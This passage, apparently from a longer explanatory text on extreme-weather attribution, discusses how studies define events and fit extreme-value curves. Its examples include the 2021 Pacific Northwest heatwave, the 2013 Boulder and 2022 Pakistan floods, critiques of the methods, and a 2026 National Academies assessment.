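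Drawing the study region around an event after it has happened also makes the event look rarer. Otto and colleagues warned that their region covered less than 1% of the world's land, so a once-in-250-years heatwave could strike somewhere on Earth every few years. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Harvey's rain in Houston. Rain that heavy has a return period of more than 9,000 years at a given station, but about 800 years anywhere on the US Gulf Coast.

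### Does this make attribution arbitrary?

If redrawing a box can raise the PR from 2 to 9, a researcher who wants a large number can get one. A team may also get one unintentionally, by choosing the region where the heat looked most striking. Slides from CNRM (2019), the French meteorological research centre, call the usual choice of scale "arbitrary" and note that different definitions of the "same" event can lead to different attribution statements. They propose calculating how rare the event was at many scales and always using the scale at which it was rarest.

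The rule has the advantage of taking the choice away from the researcher. But the scale at which the temperature was most unusual may not be the scale at which people died. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues prefer to start from the harm and define the event as closely as possible to the question the affected people are asking. Philip, Kew and colleagues apply this to heat in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (2020), which World Weather Attribution follows. Because heat damages health locally, they favour temperatures from individual stations, even though a large average would give a higher ratio. If the problem is a strained power supply, they use a national average.

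This protects against a convenient choice only if researchers state the definition before they calculate the ratio. They cannot state all of it before the event, because the event sets the threshold. But they can commit in advance to a rule for choosing the region, duration and variable, and anyone can check whether they followed it.

I would not call the result arbitrary once the definition is public, any more than a death rate is arbitrary because it depends on the age group. But knowing the harm does not always settle which definition to use. In Russia, someone asking about deaths in Moscow would need daily temperatures in the city, including the urban heat its residents lived in. Someone asking about the harvest, which fell by a quarter, would need temperature and rainfall over the farmland for the growing season. They could get different ratios for the same summer and both be correct.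 In 2011, Dole and colleagues chose the region where the heat was most intense, and Rahmstorf and Coumou chose a city with a long record; neither team started from the deaths or the harvest.

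## The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021: how a rapid study is done in days

On 29 June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, the highest temperature ever recorded in Canada. A wildfire destroyed most of the village soon afterwards. Portland, Oregon, reached 46.7°C, five degrees above its old record. On 7 July, eight days after the peak, scientists from seven countries published a World Weather Attribution study with its main finding as the title, *Western North American extreme heat virtually impossible without human-caused climate change* (2021).

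A study can be this quick because the team follows a fixed routine. World Weather Attribution developed it over four years and about two dozen studies, and Philip and colleagues described it in a 2020 protocol. By 2024 the group had done more than 50 rapid studies (Otto, Barnes and colleagues, 2024, *Formally combining different lines of evidence in extreme-event attribution*). The routine has eight steps: choose an event, define it, estimate the trend in observations, test the climate models, run the analysis in the models that pass, combine the results, describe who was vulnerable and exposed, and communicate the findings.

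### Choosing and defining the event

The team is supposed to choose events by the harm they do, regardless of how much climate change is likely to have contributed. It can set triggers, such as a number of deaths, or respond to a request from a weather service or an aid organisation. It then checks that there are enough past observations, models that can represent the event, local partners and staff time. Even so, any collection of attribution studies is biased towards extremes that warming has made more common. Cold spells, for example, have become rarer, so fewer of them come up for study. This bias also affects the collection in which climate change had worsened about three-quarters of events.

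The harm in 2021 was plain. Later estimates put the heat deaths at 619 in British Columbia, 196 in Washington and 100 in Oregon.

To define the event, the team drew a box that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, whose metropolitan areas have 9.4 million people in total. The box excludes the rainforest to the west and the dry country to the east. The team averaged each day's maximum temperature over the box and kept the highest average from each year. The value for 2021 was 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C.

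In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a three-day average might match the health effects better. They used the single hottest day because the news coverage was about it and most climate models provide it. The protocol also favours individual weather stations for heat, so the team analysed three alongside the box.

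### A curve that shifts with global temperature

The third step needs an extreme value distribution, the kind of probability curve that the Royal Statistical Society fitted to Heathrow's hottest days. World Weather Attribution normally uses the generalised extreme value distribution for yearly maxima. It gives the probability that the year's hottest day stays at or below a temperature x:

P(hottest day ≤ x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

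- The location parameter μ fixes where the curve sits on the temperature scale. The hottest day exceeds μ in about 63% of years.
- The scale parameter σ fixes how much the hottest day varies from year to year.
- The shape parameter ξ fixes how fast the upper tail thins out. If ξ is negative, which is usual for heat, the curve stops at an upper bound of μ + σ/|ξ|, and anything hotter has a probability of zero.

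Climate change enters through the location parameter:

μ = μ₀ + αT

Here T is the global mean temperature, averaged over four years to smooth out brief rises caused by El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific. The coefficient α is how many degrees local hot days warm for each degree of global warming. The scale and shape parameters stay fixed, so the whole curve shifts along the temperature axis without changing its form.

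After fitting μ₀, α, σ and ξ to the yearly data, the team uses them to calculate two probabilities and the change in intensity. P1 is the probability of exceeding 39.7°C with T at its 2021 value, and P0 is the same probability with T set 1.2°C lower, as in the late nineteenth century. The change in intensity is α × 1.2. To estimate the uncertainty, the team refits the curve about a thousand times, each time to years drawn at random from the record with replacement.

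For example, a hypothetical region has a location parameter of 32°C today and a scale parameter of 1.6°C. Its hot days warm twice as fast as the globe, so its location parameter was 29.6°C before 1.2°C of global warming. How often does its hottest day exceed 39.7°C?

| Shape ξ | Upper bound today | Return period today | Return period without warming | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 120 years | 550 years | 4.5 |
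| −0.1 | 48°C | 710 years | 21,500 years | 30 |
| −0.2 | 40°C | 13 million years | never | infinite |
| −0.4 | 36°C | never | never | undefined |

Warming adds 2.4°C in every row, because that figure depends only on α. The probability ratio rises from 4.5 to infinity and then becomes undefined, because both probabilities are zero. All four shapes lie within the 95% range of −0.5 to 0.0 that Philip and colleagues obtained for the Northwest. For very extreme heat, the number of degrees added is therefore far more dependable than the ratio, which headlines usually report.

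### When the curve rules out what happened

The team's usual practice was to leave the event under study out of the fit. For the Northwest, that produced a curve that described 1950–2020 very well and had an upper bound of 35.5°C, give or take 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded the bound by more than four degrees. Taken literally, the curve made it impossible even in the climate of 2021. The team tried two other ways of treating the year:

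| Treatment of 2021 | Return period of the heatwave |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | Impossible |
| Leave it out, but reject any curve that makes 39.7°C impossible | At least 10,000 years |
| Include it | About 1,000 years (at least 100) |

Philip and colleagues called none of the three "fully satisfying" and chose to include the event.

There is a good reason to leave such an event out. Researchers study a place because something extreme has just happened there, so counting that event makes extremes look more common than they are. But leaving it out discards the most informative observation in the record, and here it gave an absurd answer. The team argued that including the event was defensible because it had placed the box by population and terrain, not by where the heat was most unusual. That addresses the bias in choosing the place but not the bias in choosing the moment, since the heatwave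 prompted the analysis.

The results for the three weather stations had fewer problems but were no more precise. With 2021 included, the estimated return period was 700 years at Portland airport (lower limit 70), 300 years at Seattle–Tacoma airport (lower limit 40) and 1,000 years at New Westminster, near Vancouver (lower limit 70). The best estimate of the probability ratio was infinite at all three, with lower limits of 6, 7 and 170, in the same order.

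If the heatwave was rarer than once in 1,000 years, the ratio goes up, as in the table for the invented region, and the "virtually impossible" claim gets stronger. If it was more common, the ratio could be quite small. For the box, observations alone gave a ratio of 390 with a lower limit of 3.2. An event that used to be only about three times rarer would not have been virtually impossible, so the claim depends on the climate models.

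### Bringing in the models

In the fourth step, the team discards climate models that cannot reproduce the region's seasonal cycle, its geographical pattern of heat, or the scale and shape of the observed curve. In the Northwest study, 21 models passed, with 224 simulations between them. Only one of three models from a project designed for event attribution passed.

In the fifth step, the team repeats the calculation in each model that passed. Because a model may run too hot or too cold, the team uses the model's own once-in-1,000-years day instead of 39.7°C, and calculates how rare that day would have been without warming. This is sensible, but it carries the uncertain return period from the observations into every model result.

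The sixth step combines everything. Otto and colleagues describe the current method, which refines the one used in 2021. Different observational data sets all record the same weather, so averaging them does not average out luck. Each model simulates its own weather, so across models luck does average out. A model whose estimate has variance s² gets the weight 1/(s² + r²), where r² is an extra allowance that stays at zero unless the models disagree by more than chance weather can explain. The observations and the models then go into one weighted average:

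combined estimate = (w_obs × observed estimate + w_mod × model estimate) / (w_obs + w_mod)

Each weight w is one divided by the variance of that estimate. For probability ratios the team averages the logarithms.

In the Northwest, climate change added an estimated 3.1°C (1.2 to 4.8) to the heat based on observations alone, and 2.0°C (1.2 to 2.8) when observations were combined with models. These ranges imply that the models averaged roughly 1.7°C and received about four-fifths of the weight. A plain average of observations and models would have been about 2.4°C.

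Otto and colleagues calculate both the weighted and the plain average, and use judgement to choose between them. Weighting can make the result overconfident if the models share a flaw, but the plain average can have a range too wide to support any conclusion. They prefer weighting partly because missing a real effect could create "dangerously false feelings of security". That is a judgement about which mistake is worse, and readers who regard World Weather Attribution as an advocacy group may well object to it. In this case, though, weighting made the estimate smaller.

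The team does not combine observations and models that clearly conflict. Even when they agree, it checks whether the curve fits, how good the data are, whether the trend continues in simulations of the future, and whether physics and other published research support the result.

The Northwest study also checked whether unusual conditions had made this a different kind of heatwave from earlier ones. The high-pressure system over the region was the strongest there since at least 1948, but about 1% of earlier June and July days had a very similar pattern, which is normal for weather of this type. The spring had been dry in Oregon but wet north of Vancouver Island. El Niño was absent, and it has almost no effect on the region's hottest days.

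This left two explanations. The heatwave might have been extremely bad luck on top of steady warming, or warming might have started a new process that amplifies heat and makes such events much more common than the old data suggest. All the published numbers are based on the first explanation. World Weather Attribution said so clearly in 2021 and added that there was no sign of a new process in the climate models.

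### Who was exposed, and what the public was told

The seventh step is mostly descriptive. Governments issued timely warnings and opened cooling centres, but only 39% of households in Vancouver had air conditioning, and some towns had no heat plan. On 28 June, hospitals in the four north-western US states recorded 1,038 emergency visits for heat illness, compared with nine on the same date in 2019. The protocol keeps such facts separate from the calculation because preparedness can change faster than the climate. In Paris and Barcelona, excess deaths from heat more than halved after the cities introduced heat plans.

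The last step is to communicate the result, and the team departed from its own advice on how to do this. Philip and colleagues had warned in 2020 against publishing only a lower limit, because most popular accounts drop the words "at least" and because a lower limit understates the likeliest result. A year later, the team's headline number was "at least 150 times rarer". It had little choice, because many of its best estimates were infinite and it had replaced them with 10,000 to be able to average them. The phrase "virtually impossible" probably conveyed the result better, since a once-in-1,000-years event that was at least 150 times rarer without warming would have happened at most once in 150,000 years.

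### What held and what changed

The peer-reviewed version appeared in December 2022, seventeen months after the rapid one. The team had replaced some forecast data with final data, which changed the temperatures only slightly.

| | Rapid summary, July 2021 | Peer-reviewed paper, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Return period in 2021 | About 1,000 years | About 1,000 years (at least 100) |
| PR | At least 150 | At least 150 |
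| Heat added by climate change | About 2°C | 2.0°C (1.2 to 2.8) |
| Further heat at 2°C of global warming | About 1°C | 1.3°C (0.8 to 1.7) |
| Return period at 2°C of global warming | 5 to 10 years | 5 to 10 years, with large uncertainties |

The numbers held up, but largely the same people had produced them with the same method, so this tests whether haste caused errors, not whether the method is sound. The last row deserves more doubt than it got in 2021. It uses the best estimate, that another 0.8°C of warming would make such heat 175 times more likely, but the lower limit is 3 times, which would make the return period about 330 years.

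McKinnon and Simpson (2022) took a different approach in *How Unexpected Was the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave?* They removed the warming trend and measured the heat at each weather station in standard deviations from normal for the time of year. They then searched a large set of simulations from one climate model for places with similar temperature statistics. The model produced anomalies as large as the biggest ones of 2021 only about once in 100,000 years.

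That is a hundred times rarer than World Weather Attribution's figure, though the two measure different things. McKinnon and Simpson's figure covers the most extreme anomalies at single stations in early summer, while World Weather Attribution's covers the hottest day of the year across a large box. Still, 1,000 years looks like only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

McKinnon and Simpson support the rapid study on two other points. They found no evidence in the historical data that the hottest days are warming faster than the average. This counts against a new amplifying process so far, although their model projects one for the most extreme heat in future. They also found that average summer maximum temperatures in the region had risen by about 1.5°C since 1960. That figure does not depend on an extreme value curve, and it makes 2°C of added heat since the nineteenth century quite plausible.

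Malinina and Gillett (2024), in *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought*, instead estimated a shorter return period. They objected to earlier studies' use of arbitrary rectangular regions, a problem of event definition that had also arisen with the Russian heatwave. Gillett had also co-authored the World Weather Attribution study.

Bad luck is a believable explanation for the heatwave, because events this rare in one place are more frequent worldwide. Philip and colleagues estimated that the land surface has room for about 60 separate heatwaves of this size, so if each place gets one like it every 1,000 years, the world gets one about every 15 years. Thompson, Kennedy-Asser and colleagues (2022), in *The 2021 western North America heat wave among the most extreme events*, ranked heatwaves worldwide by how far they exceeded the local range of temperatures.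 They found only five since 1960 that were more extreme, as Axios' *Last year's Northwest heat wave was one of globe's worst* (2022) reported. Counting 2021, that is six in about 60 years, or one a decade. The two studies use different measures, so their results agree only loosely.

### Can the fitted curve mistake El Niño for climate change?

Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2023) raised a more basic objection in *On the attribution of weather events to climate change*. World Weather Attribution takes an α above zero as a sign that climate change affects the extreme, but the three Harvard researchers asked whether α could be above zero without any climate change.

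Researchers took 1,800 years of a climate simulation in which greenhouse gas levels never change, cut it into 18 pieces about as long as the real record, and fitted the same kind of curve to each. For extreme heat in south-eastern Australia, the median α was 4.9, as if each degree of global warming made heatwaves nearly five degrees hotter. The median was 1.1 for Siberian heat and close to zero for drought in Madagascar.

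They suggest El Niño explains the Australian result. It warms Australia's hot days a lot and the globe a little, so the two temperatures rise and fall together even though neither causes the other. Exogeneity therefore fails, as it did for the barometer and the rain. Smoothing global temperature over four years evidently does not remove the problem.

This bias shrinks a great deal once warming dominates the record. Suppose smoothed global temperature has a standard deviation of 0.08°C from natural swings and 0.29°C from a steady 1°C rise over a century. Suppose also that Australia's hot days warm by 1°C for each degree of man-made warming and by 4.9°C for each degree of natural variation. A straight-line fit weights these two slopes by their variances and gives about 1.3. The standard deviations are invented, but in this example the estimate is about 30% too high, which is a real error, though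 most of the estimated effect is real. The researchers' own simulations with rising greenhouse gases also support a smaller bias, with a median α of only 0.4 for Australia.

They also note that replacing global temperature with carbon dioxide in the formula would remove the false signal from the unchanging simulation. According to the protocol, this substitution hardly changes results from real data. If so, El Niño cannot be contributing much to those results. Sherman and colleagues did not test the Northwest, and their objection is weak there because El Niño barely affects the region's hottest days.

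Their complaint about scarce data is harder to answer. In Siberia an ordinary bell curve fitted the observations about as well as the extreme value curve, yet the two can imply very different probabilities for a rare event. Their estimate of α there was 1.8, with a 95% range of −1.2 to 4.8, and it depended heavily on whether a resampled record included the heatwave itself. The same difficulty arose in the Northwest. The study of drought in Madagascar used 14 data points. World Weather Attribution had not attributed that drought to climate change either, so the dispute is about whether such a calculation was worth doing.

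Sherman and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that the Australian and Madagascan data do not justify including α at all. By their own statistical test, the observations did support including it, clearly in Australia and marginally in Madagascar, although most of the model simulations did not.

The main reply is that World Weather Attribution never relies on the observed fit alone, as Sherman and colleagues acknowledge. Exogeneity holds in a climate model because the researcher sets the greenhouse gases. This reply is good but limited, because only one of the models in the Northwest study came with separate simulations of a world without human influence, each set covering about 4,000 years. The others simulated the changing climate since the nineteenth century, and the team fitted the same sliding curve to them. The models are therefore a good check against flukes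 in the single real record, but a weaker one against a curve of the wrong shape.

### How often rapid results change

A revision rate is hard to calculate because many rapid studies never get a second version. According to the protocol, a study that uses established methods is often not new enough for a journal. When researchers have revisited results, they have mostly found an effect in the same direction but estimated it somewhat less precisely. For Siberia, Sherman and colleagues got a central estimate similar to World Weather Attribution's, but their range was wide enough to include no effect.

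Changing the method can also alter the probability ratio. Otto and colleagues no longer replace infinite ratios with 10,000. When they applied this change to a 2023 heatwave in Madagascar, the probability ratio fell from 4,920 to 3,660, while its upper limit rose from 30,000 to 199,000. They consider the exact values meaningless and conclude only that the trend is strong.

Barnes and colleagues did a rapid study of the heatwaves in England and Wales in May and June 2026. Their estimate of total deaths was close to the health agency's count, but the number they attributed to climate change may still be revised, because observations implied about twice as much added heat as the climate model did. The gap between observations and models was similar for the Northwest heatwave, and in both cases the published result is closer to the models. Otto and colleagues note that models underestimate the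 observed trend in extreme heat, so a later correction would probably raise these figures, unless natural variability has inflated the observed trend in the way that Sherman and colleagues describe.

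## Floods in Colorado and Pakistan: when models and observations disagree

For the Pacific Northwest heatwave, observations and climate models differed over how many degrees warming had added, but both showed that it had added some. For heavy rain, observations and models can disagree even about whether the change is an increase or a decrease. After floods around Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, one team found that climate change had made such rain rarer, and another found that it had made that week's rain about 30% heavier. After the Pakistan floods of 2022, the scientists who studied the rain declined to give an overall figure.

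### Why rain is harder than heat

The Clausius–Clapeyron equation implies that air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If nothing else changed, a storm would draw in that much more moisture and drop that much more rain. For 1.2°C of warming, the increase would be 8 to 9%.

This is a small change to look for. In *Multi-method attribution analysis of extreme precipitation in Boulder, Colorado* (2016), Eden, Wolter and colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution to records from 116 rain gauges in the region. In their fitted distribution, 7% more rain makes a once-in-100-years daily total only about 1.5 times as likely, whereas in the earlier invented example, 1°C of warming made a city's once-in-100-years July about four times as likely.

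Rainfall records are also less reliable than temperature records. A storm can drench one valley and miss the next, so one gauge's reading is a poor guide to rainfall nearby. *Frontiers in attributing climate extremes and associated impacts* reports that recent data come from only some of the world's stations, that some "daily" totals cover only part of a day, and that a flood can disable the gauge. Satellites fill some gaps, but different satellite products can disagree widely where gauges are scarce.

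Many climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes roughly 100 km wide, which are too large to represent a thunderstorm or a steep mountain front. Rain also depends on the winds that carry moisture in and lift it. Climate change may alter those winds, but *Attribution of climate extreme events* (Trenberth, Fasullo and Shepherd, 2015) points out that the changes are small compared with natural variability and can differ considerably from one model run to the next.

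Rain is only one cause of a flood. Dams, levees, drains and buildings affect where the water goes, and people have changed all of them while the climate warmed. The Boulder and Pakistan studies therefore estimate the effect of climate change on the rain, not on the flooding.

### Boulder, 2013: a study that found no increase

About 430 mm of rain fell on the Boulder area between 9 and 16 September 2013, where the whole month usually brings less than 50 mm. The floods killed nine or ten people and caused billions of dollars in damage.

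Martin Hoerling of NOAA, who had also worked on Dole's study of the Russian heatwave, led the first attribution study. His team used one climate model to compare September rain in north-east Colorado in 1871–1900 and 1983–2012, simulating more than 10,000 five-day spells for each period. In the later period the air was moister, but five-day rain totals in the model's top 1% occurred 44% less often.

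In *Rising atmospheric moisture from global warming not to blame* (2014), team member Klaus Wolter explained why this was not a contradiction. Moisture is necessary for such rain but not sufficient. The heaviest rain near Boulder falls when winds from the east push moist air up the steep mountain slopes, as the remnants of a hurricane did in September 1938. Warming might make such weather systems rarer. It might also warm the air higher up, which would stop moist air from rising. The team had not yet tested either hypothesis.

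The local newspaper's headline was "Climate change not to blame for 2013 Colorado floods". Climate Central (2014) reported that Trenberth called the study "largely irrelevant" because the record moisture would probably not have been there without climate change. Hoerling replied that the model had accounted for the warm Pacific and the moisture flowing from it. However, when the team ran the model with the actual sea temperatures of September 2013, it reproduced neither the heavy rain nor the unusual moisture.

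### Taking the storm as given

Trenberth and colleagues then criticised the usual method. They saw little point in asking whether climate change had made a weather pattern more likely when models could not answer reliably. They proposed taking the pattern as given and asking how warmer seas, moister air and higher sea levels had changed its effects. Climate scientists now call this the storyline approach.

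One of Trenberth and colleagues' examples was Superstorm Sandy, which flooded parts of New York in 2012. European forecasters had run two sets of simulations starting five days before the storm reached land, one with the real sea temperatures and one with average temperatures, which were 1 to 1.5°C cooler along the coast. The storm's track barely changed, but the warmer sea made the rain 35% heavier and the winds 3.6 metres per second faster. Trenberth and colleagues thought that human-caused warming accounted for only a third to a half of the extra sea warmth. If the rain responded in proportion, human-caused warming made it about 12 to 18% heavier.

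They had no such experiment for Boulder, and instead argued from satellite images that the moisture came from the Pacific west of Mexico, where the sea was more than 1°C warmer than normal. Eden and colleagues traced the moist air backwards for up to ten days and found that the main source was the Gulf of Mexico. In summer, the Gulf has warmed 0.8 times as fast as the globe, compared with 1.5 times for the coastal Pacific. With 1°C of global warming, the 7% rule gives about 6% more moisture from the Gulf and 10% from the Pacific, so a storyline with the wrong source could misestimate the increase in moisture by nearly a factor of two.

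In *Diagnosing conditional anthropogenic contributions to heavy Colorado rainfall in September 2013*, Pall, Patricola and colleagues (2017) then ran the missing experiment. They started a detailed regional weather model with the observed weather of 7 September 2013. Every six hours, they updated the conditions at the edges of the model's map to keep the large-scale pattern close to the real one. They ran the model 101 times with small random variations, then another 101 times after subtracting an estimate of human influence from the temperature, moisture, winds and sea surface. They took that estimate from global simulations with and without human emissions.

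Human influence increased the week's rain by 30% (±9%). The local air was 1.3°C warmer, which would have let it hold only about 9% more vapour. Pall and colleagues suggest that the storm amplified the difference, because condensing vapour releases heat, which strengthens the rising air and draws in more moisture. The winds also shifted slightly, bringing more moisture from the Gulf and the Pacific, so the experiment did not hold the weather pattern completely fixed.

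Pall and colleagues also calculated a probability ratio. The rain matched or exceeded the observed total in 54% of the runs with human influence and 27% of those without it, a ratio of 2.0. Because this ratio was sensitive to the exact threshold, they concluded more cautiously that it was "at least 1.3".

### What a storyline leaves out

The 54% does not mean that Boulder should expect such a week every other September. It is the probability of that much rain once this weather pattern has already occurred. If only one pattern can bring such rain, the full probability ratio is a product:

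PR = (change in the probability of the pattern) × (change in the probability of the rain, given the pattern)

A storyline estimates only how the rain from a given weather pattern has changed. If the pattern had become half as common but its rain had become twice as likely to reach the threshold, such floods would be no more frequent than before. A storyline can therefore help explain why a storm dropped so much rain, but it doesn't show whether a town should expect such storms more often.

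This could in principle reconcile the Boulder studies, which asked different questions:

| Study | What it held fixed | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hoerling and colleagues, one climate model | The month | 0.56 for the heaviest 1% of five-day totals |
| Eden and colleagues, rain gauges | Nothing | 1.9 (1.1 to 4.1) for five-day rain |
| Eden and colleagues, one model with and without emissions | Nothing | 0.72 (0.25 to 1.22) for five-day rain |
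| Pall and colleagues, regional model | The weather pattern | 2.0 (at least 1.3) for the week's rain |

But 0.56 and 2.0 can both be right only if the weather pattern is now 0.28 times as common as in the nineteenth century, a fall of 72%. This is a rough calculation, because the two studies defined the event differently and other patterns can also bring heavy rain. Even so, such a large fall is hard to reconcile with Trenberth's view that the winds have changed little. It seems more likely that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

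Eden and colleagues concluded that they could not detect a change in five-day rain, and that moisture physics alone would have overstated the rise in risk. Because neighbouring gauges catch the same storms, the 116 gauges provided only about as much information on five-day rain as 12 independent ones. The gauge results were compatible with the full 7% increase per degree of warming expected from moisture physics, so the conclusion about overstated risk rests mainly on the models, which were too coarse to represent the mountains properly.

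Storylines have another weakness, which Pall and colleagues call "over-conditioning". A record downpour requires many conditions to coincide. If researchers recreate those conditions too exactly, almost any change to them will produce less rain, and the extra rain will seem to be due to climate change. Pall and colleagues partly defend their study by noting that removing human influence barely changed their large-scale pattern.

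The conventional method also holds some conditions fixed. Pall and colleagues, drawing on work by Shepherd, note that a study using observed sea temperatures gives an answer only for that state of the ocean, including any El Niño. The two approaches therefore differ in how much they hold fixed.

### Pakistan, 2022: no overall figure

Monsoon rain flooded large parts of Pakistan between mid-June and the end of August 2022. Nearly 1,500 people died, and the floods affected more than 33 million. The southern provinces of Sindh and Balochistan received seven and eight times their usual August rain.

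The rapid study, World Weather Attribution's *Climate change likely increased extreme monsoon rainfall, flooding highly vulnerable communities*, appeared in September 2022. It followed the group's usual protocol and used two event definitions, both with a return period of about 100 years. The peer-reviewed version, Otto, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Climate change increased extreme monsoon rainfall, flooding highly vulnerable communities in Pakistan*, added details of the models:

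| | Wettest 60 days, Indus basin | Wettest 5 days, Sindh and Balochistan |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in rain, observations | About 50% | About 75% |
| Increase in rain, models' best estimates | Up to 30% | Up to 50% |
| Models that passed the tests | 21 | 11 |
| Increase expected from the 7% rule | 8 to 9% | 8 to 9% |

Most of the models that passed showed a much smaller change than the observations. The observed 75% increase is also nearly nine times what extra moisture alone would produce. Either warming altered the monsoon in other ways, or much of the increase came from something else.

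Natural variability is a plausible explanation for the disagreement. A couple of very wet years near the end of a short record can make the trend look steep. The three rainfall data sets began in 1950, 1979 and 2000, and the team included 2022 in its fit. La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, tends to bring Pakistan more rain, and the floods of 2010 and 2022 both came during La Niña. Irrigation can also affect the monsoon.

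The team therefore did not combine the observations and models into one result, and called the overall role of climate change "infeasible to quantify". The models that passed were also too similar in design for their agreement to be strong evidence. The team did report that most models and observations showed intense rain getting heavier as Pakistan warmed, with some models showing an increase of up to 50%. The title of the rapid study said that climate change had "likely increased" the rain. The title of the journal version dropped "likely", although the conclusions in the abstract are no more certain.

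Otto said it was "hard to put a precise figure" on the contribution of warming but that its fingerprints were evident, according to Imperial College London's *Climate change likely increased heavy rain that led to deadly floods*. Dawn's *Climate change likely made Pakistan's extreme rainfall more intense* (2022) was less careful. It reported that warming had made the five-day rain about 75% more intense, which treats the observed increase as if warming were known to have caused all of it. WMO's *Climate change likely increased intense rainfall in Pakistan* (2022) stayed closer to the study, reporting that some models suggested climate change could account for the whole increase but that the uncertainties were considerable.

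Otto and colleagues also looked at monsoon depressions, the low-pressure systems that bring much of the rain. These usually head for northern Pakistan, but in 2022 all eight went to the south. Extreme heat in May may have drawn them there by deepening the low pressure over Pakistan, and World Weather Attribution had already found that climate change made that spring's heatwave 30 times more likely. If the heat did draw the depressions south, warming affected where the storms went as well as how much water they carried. A storyline that took the eight depressions as given would miss this effect, though the team did not estimate its size.

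### Exposure and poverty

The scale of the disaster also depended on how people had managed the river and where they lived. Otto and colleagues cite research on the 2010 floods which found that most of the damage came from silted channels, failed levees, and water backing up behind dams and barrages. Pakistan's authorities have long breached levees and diverted water into the countryside to protect cities. Many rural families lived in mud houses on the flood plain and depended on farming, so they could lose their homes and income together.

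The Pakistan Red Crescent Society found that a flood wall had limited the damage in several north-western districts, even though the flooding there was as intense as in 2010. The study does not estimate how much of the damage was due to rain and how much to vulnerability.

Zachariah also co-wrote a 2025 study of a later monsoon in Pakistan. It again found that climate change had made the rain heavier, though the terrain and the monsoon's variability left some uncertainty (Mongabay, *Deadly monsoon rains in Pakistan made worse by climate change*, 2025).

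### False alarms and misses

A study can wrongly blame climate change for an event (a false alarm) or overlook a real effect (a miss). The usual statistical test assumes no effect unless the data clearly show one. Trenberth and colleagues objected that this makes misses too common, because every study has to start as if nobody knew that warmer air holds more water.

A hypothetical study shows the trade-off. Its 95% range runs from half to double its best estimate, which is about as precise as the five-day gauge result for Boulder. Suppose that warming either had no effect on a downpour or made it 1.5 times as likely:

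| The researchers report an increase if | False alarms when there is no effect | Misses when the true ratio is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole 95% range is above 1 | 2.5% | 79% |
| The best estimate is above 1 | 50% | 13% |

With data this imprecise, no rule avoids both errors. More rainfall data would help, but collecting it would take decades, and some people need an answer within days.

Trenberth and colleagues wanted researchers to use what they already know about warming and ask how large its effect was, not whether it had one. They complained that over two-thirds of the 22 articles in a 2014 collection focused on atmospheric circulation and generally found little or no human influence. None of the eight articles on heavy rain or snow traced where the moisture came from.

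There are good arguments for the traditional assumption of no effect, which Allen defended in 2011. Trenberth and colleagues accept that when a conventional study finds an effect, it provides independent evidence that humans are changing extremes. A study that assumes an effect cannot provide such evidence. The Boulder flood also shows that a general rule about moisture may not hold for a particular place and season. Eden and colleagues therefore asked for experiments that do "not prescribe the answer".

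The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian Naomi Oreskes argued in *Climate Change Attribution* (2018) that neither approach is right or wrong in itself, because it depends on the context whether overestimating or underestimating harm is worse. Peter Stott and two colleagues had already replied to similar criticism in *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?* (2017). They said attribution is mainly about estimating the size of an effect, and that researchers can choose how much to hold fixed as long as they say so.

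I find Stott's reply persuasive, because reporting a range avoids most of the problem. The model result of 0.72 for Boulder has a range of 0.25 to 1.22, so such rain could have become anywhere from a quarter as likely to about a fifth more likely. That range supports the summary "no detectable change" but not the claim "not to blame".

An inconclusive result is also different from evidence that an effect is small. Carbon Brief reports that World Weather Attribution found climate change had played "no more than a small part" in the food crisis during Madagascar's 2019 to 2021 drought. In Pakistan, the effect may have been large, but the team could not measure it. After the 2023 floods in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, researchers could not find a rainfall data set reliable enough to test for an effect.

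## The 2026 US National Academies report and the dispute over the field

Event attribution has given firmer answers about heatwaves than about the floods in Colorado and Pakistan. A committee of 14 experts found the same unevenness across the field in its assessment for the National Academies, private non-profit institutions that have advised the US government on science since 1863. The committee's report, *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts* (2026), came out on 16 July. By then, lawyers were citing attribution studies in lawsuits against oil companies, and allies of the industry had been attacking the committee since its first meeting in November 2024.

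### Confidence by type of event

The Academies first assessed the field in *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016). According to C2ES, a US climate think tank, that assessment rated each type of event on how well scientists understood the physics, how good the records were and how well models simulated it. The 2026 ranking is similar, but some types have moved up. The labels below are approximate because those for 2026 mostly come from a description of the committee's chart in VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*.

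| Type of event | Confidence in 2016 | Confidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat and cold | Highest | Highest |
| Heavy rain | Medium | High if it covers a large area |
| Drought | Medium | Medium |
| Hurricanes and other tropical cyclones | Low | Medium |
| Wildfires | Low | Medium |
| Large storms outside the tropics | Little or none | Low |
| Severe thunderstorms, including hail and tornadoes | Little or none | Lowest |

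Accounts of the middle rows differ. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reported that confidence in attributing a specific hurricane or wildfire is still low. But four committee members (Smiley, Singh and colleagues) called confidence in climate change's contribution to tropical cyclones "relatively high" in *How do scientists know if climate change made a heat wave*. They are probably describing different things, since researchers can say with some confidence that warming added rain to a hurricane, but not that it made the hurricane form. Fires are similar. The committee's chair, the atmospheric scientist James Hurrell, listed dangerous fire weather among the strong results in Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, but the behaviour of an individual fire is still hard to attribute.

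The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) credits the progress partly to longer satellite and radar records and partly to larger sets of simulations, which make it easier to separate human influence from natural variability. Researchers also more often apply several methods to the same event. Researchers using different methods agreed that climate change had increased Hurricane Harvey's rain, with estimates ranging from roughly 20% to 38%.

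### Damage, missing records and combined extremes

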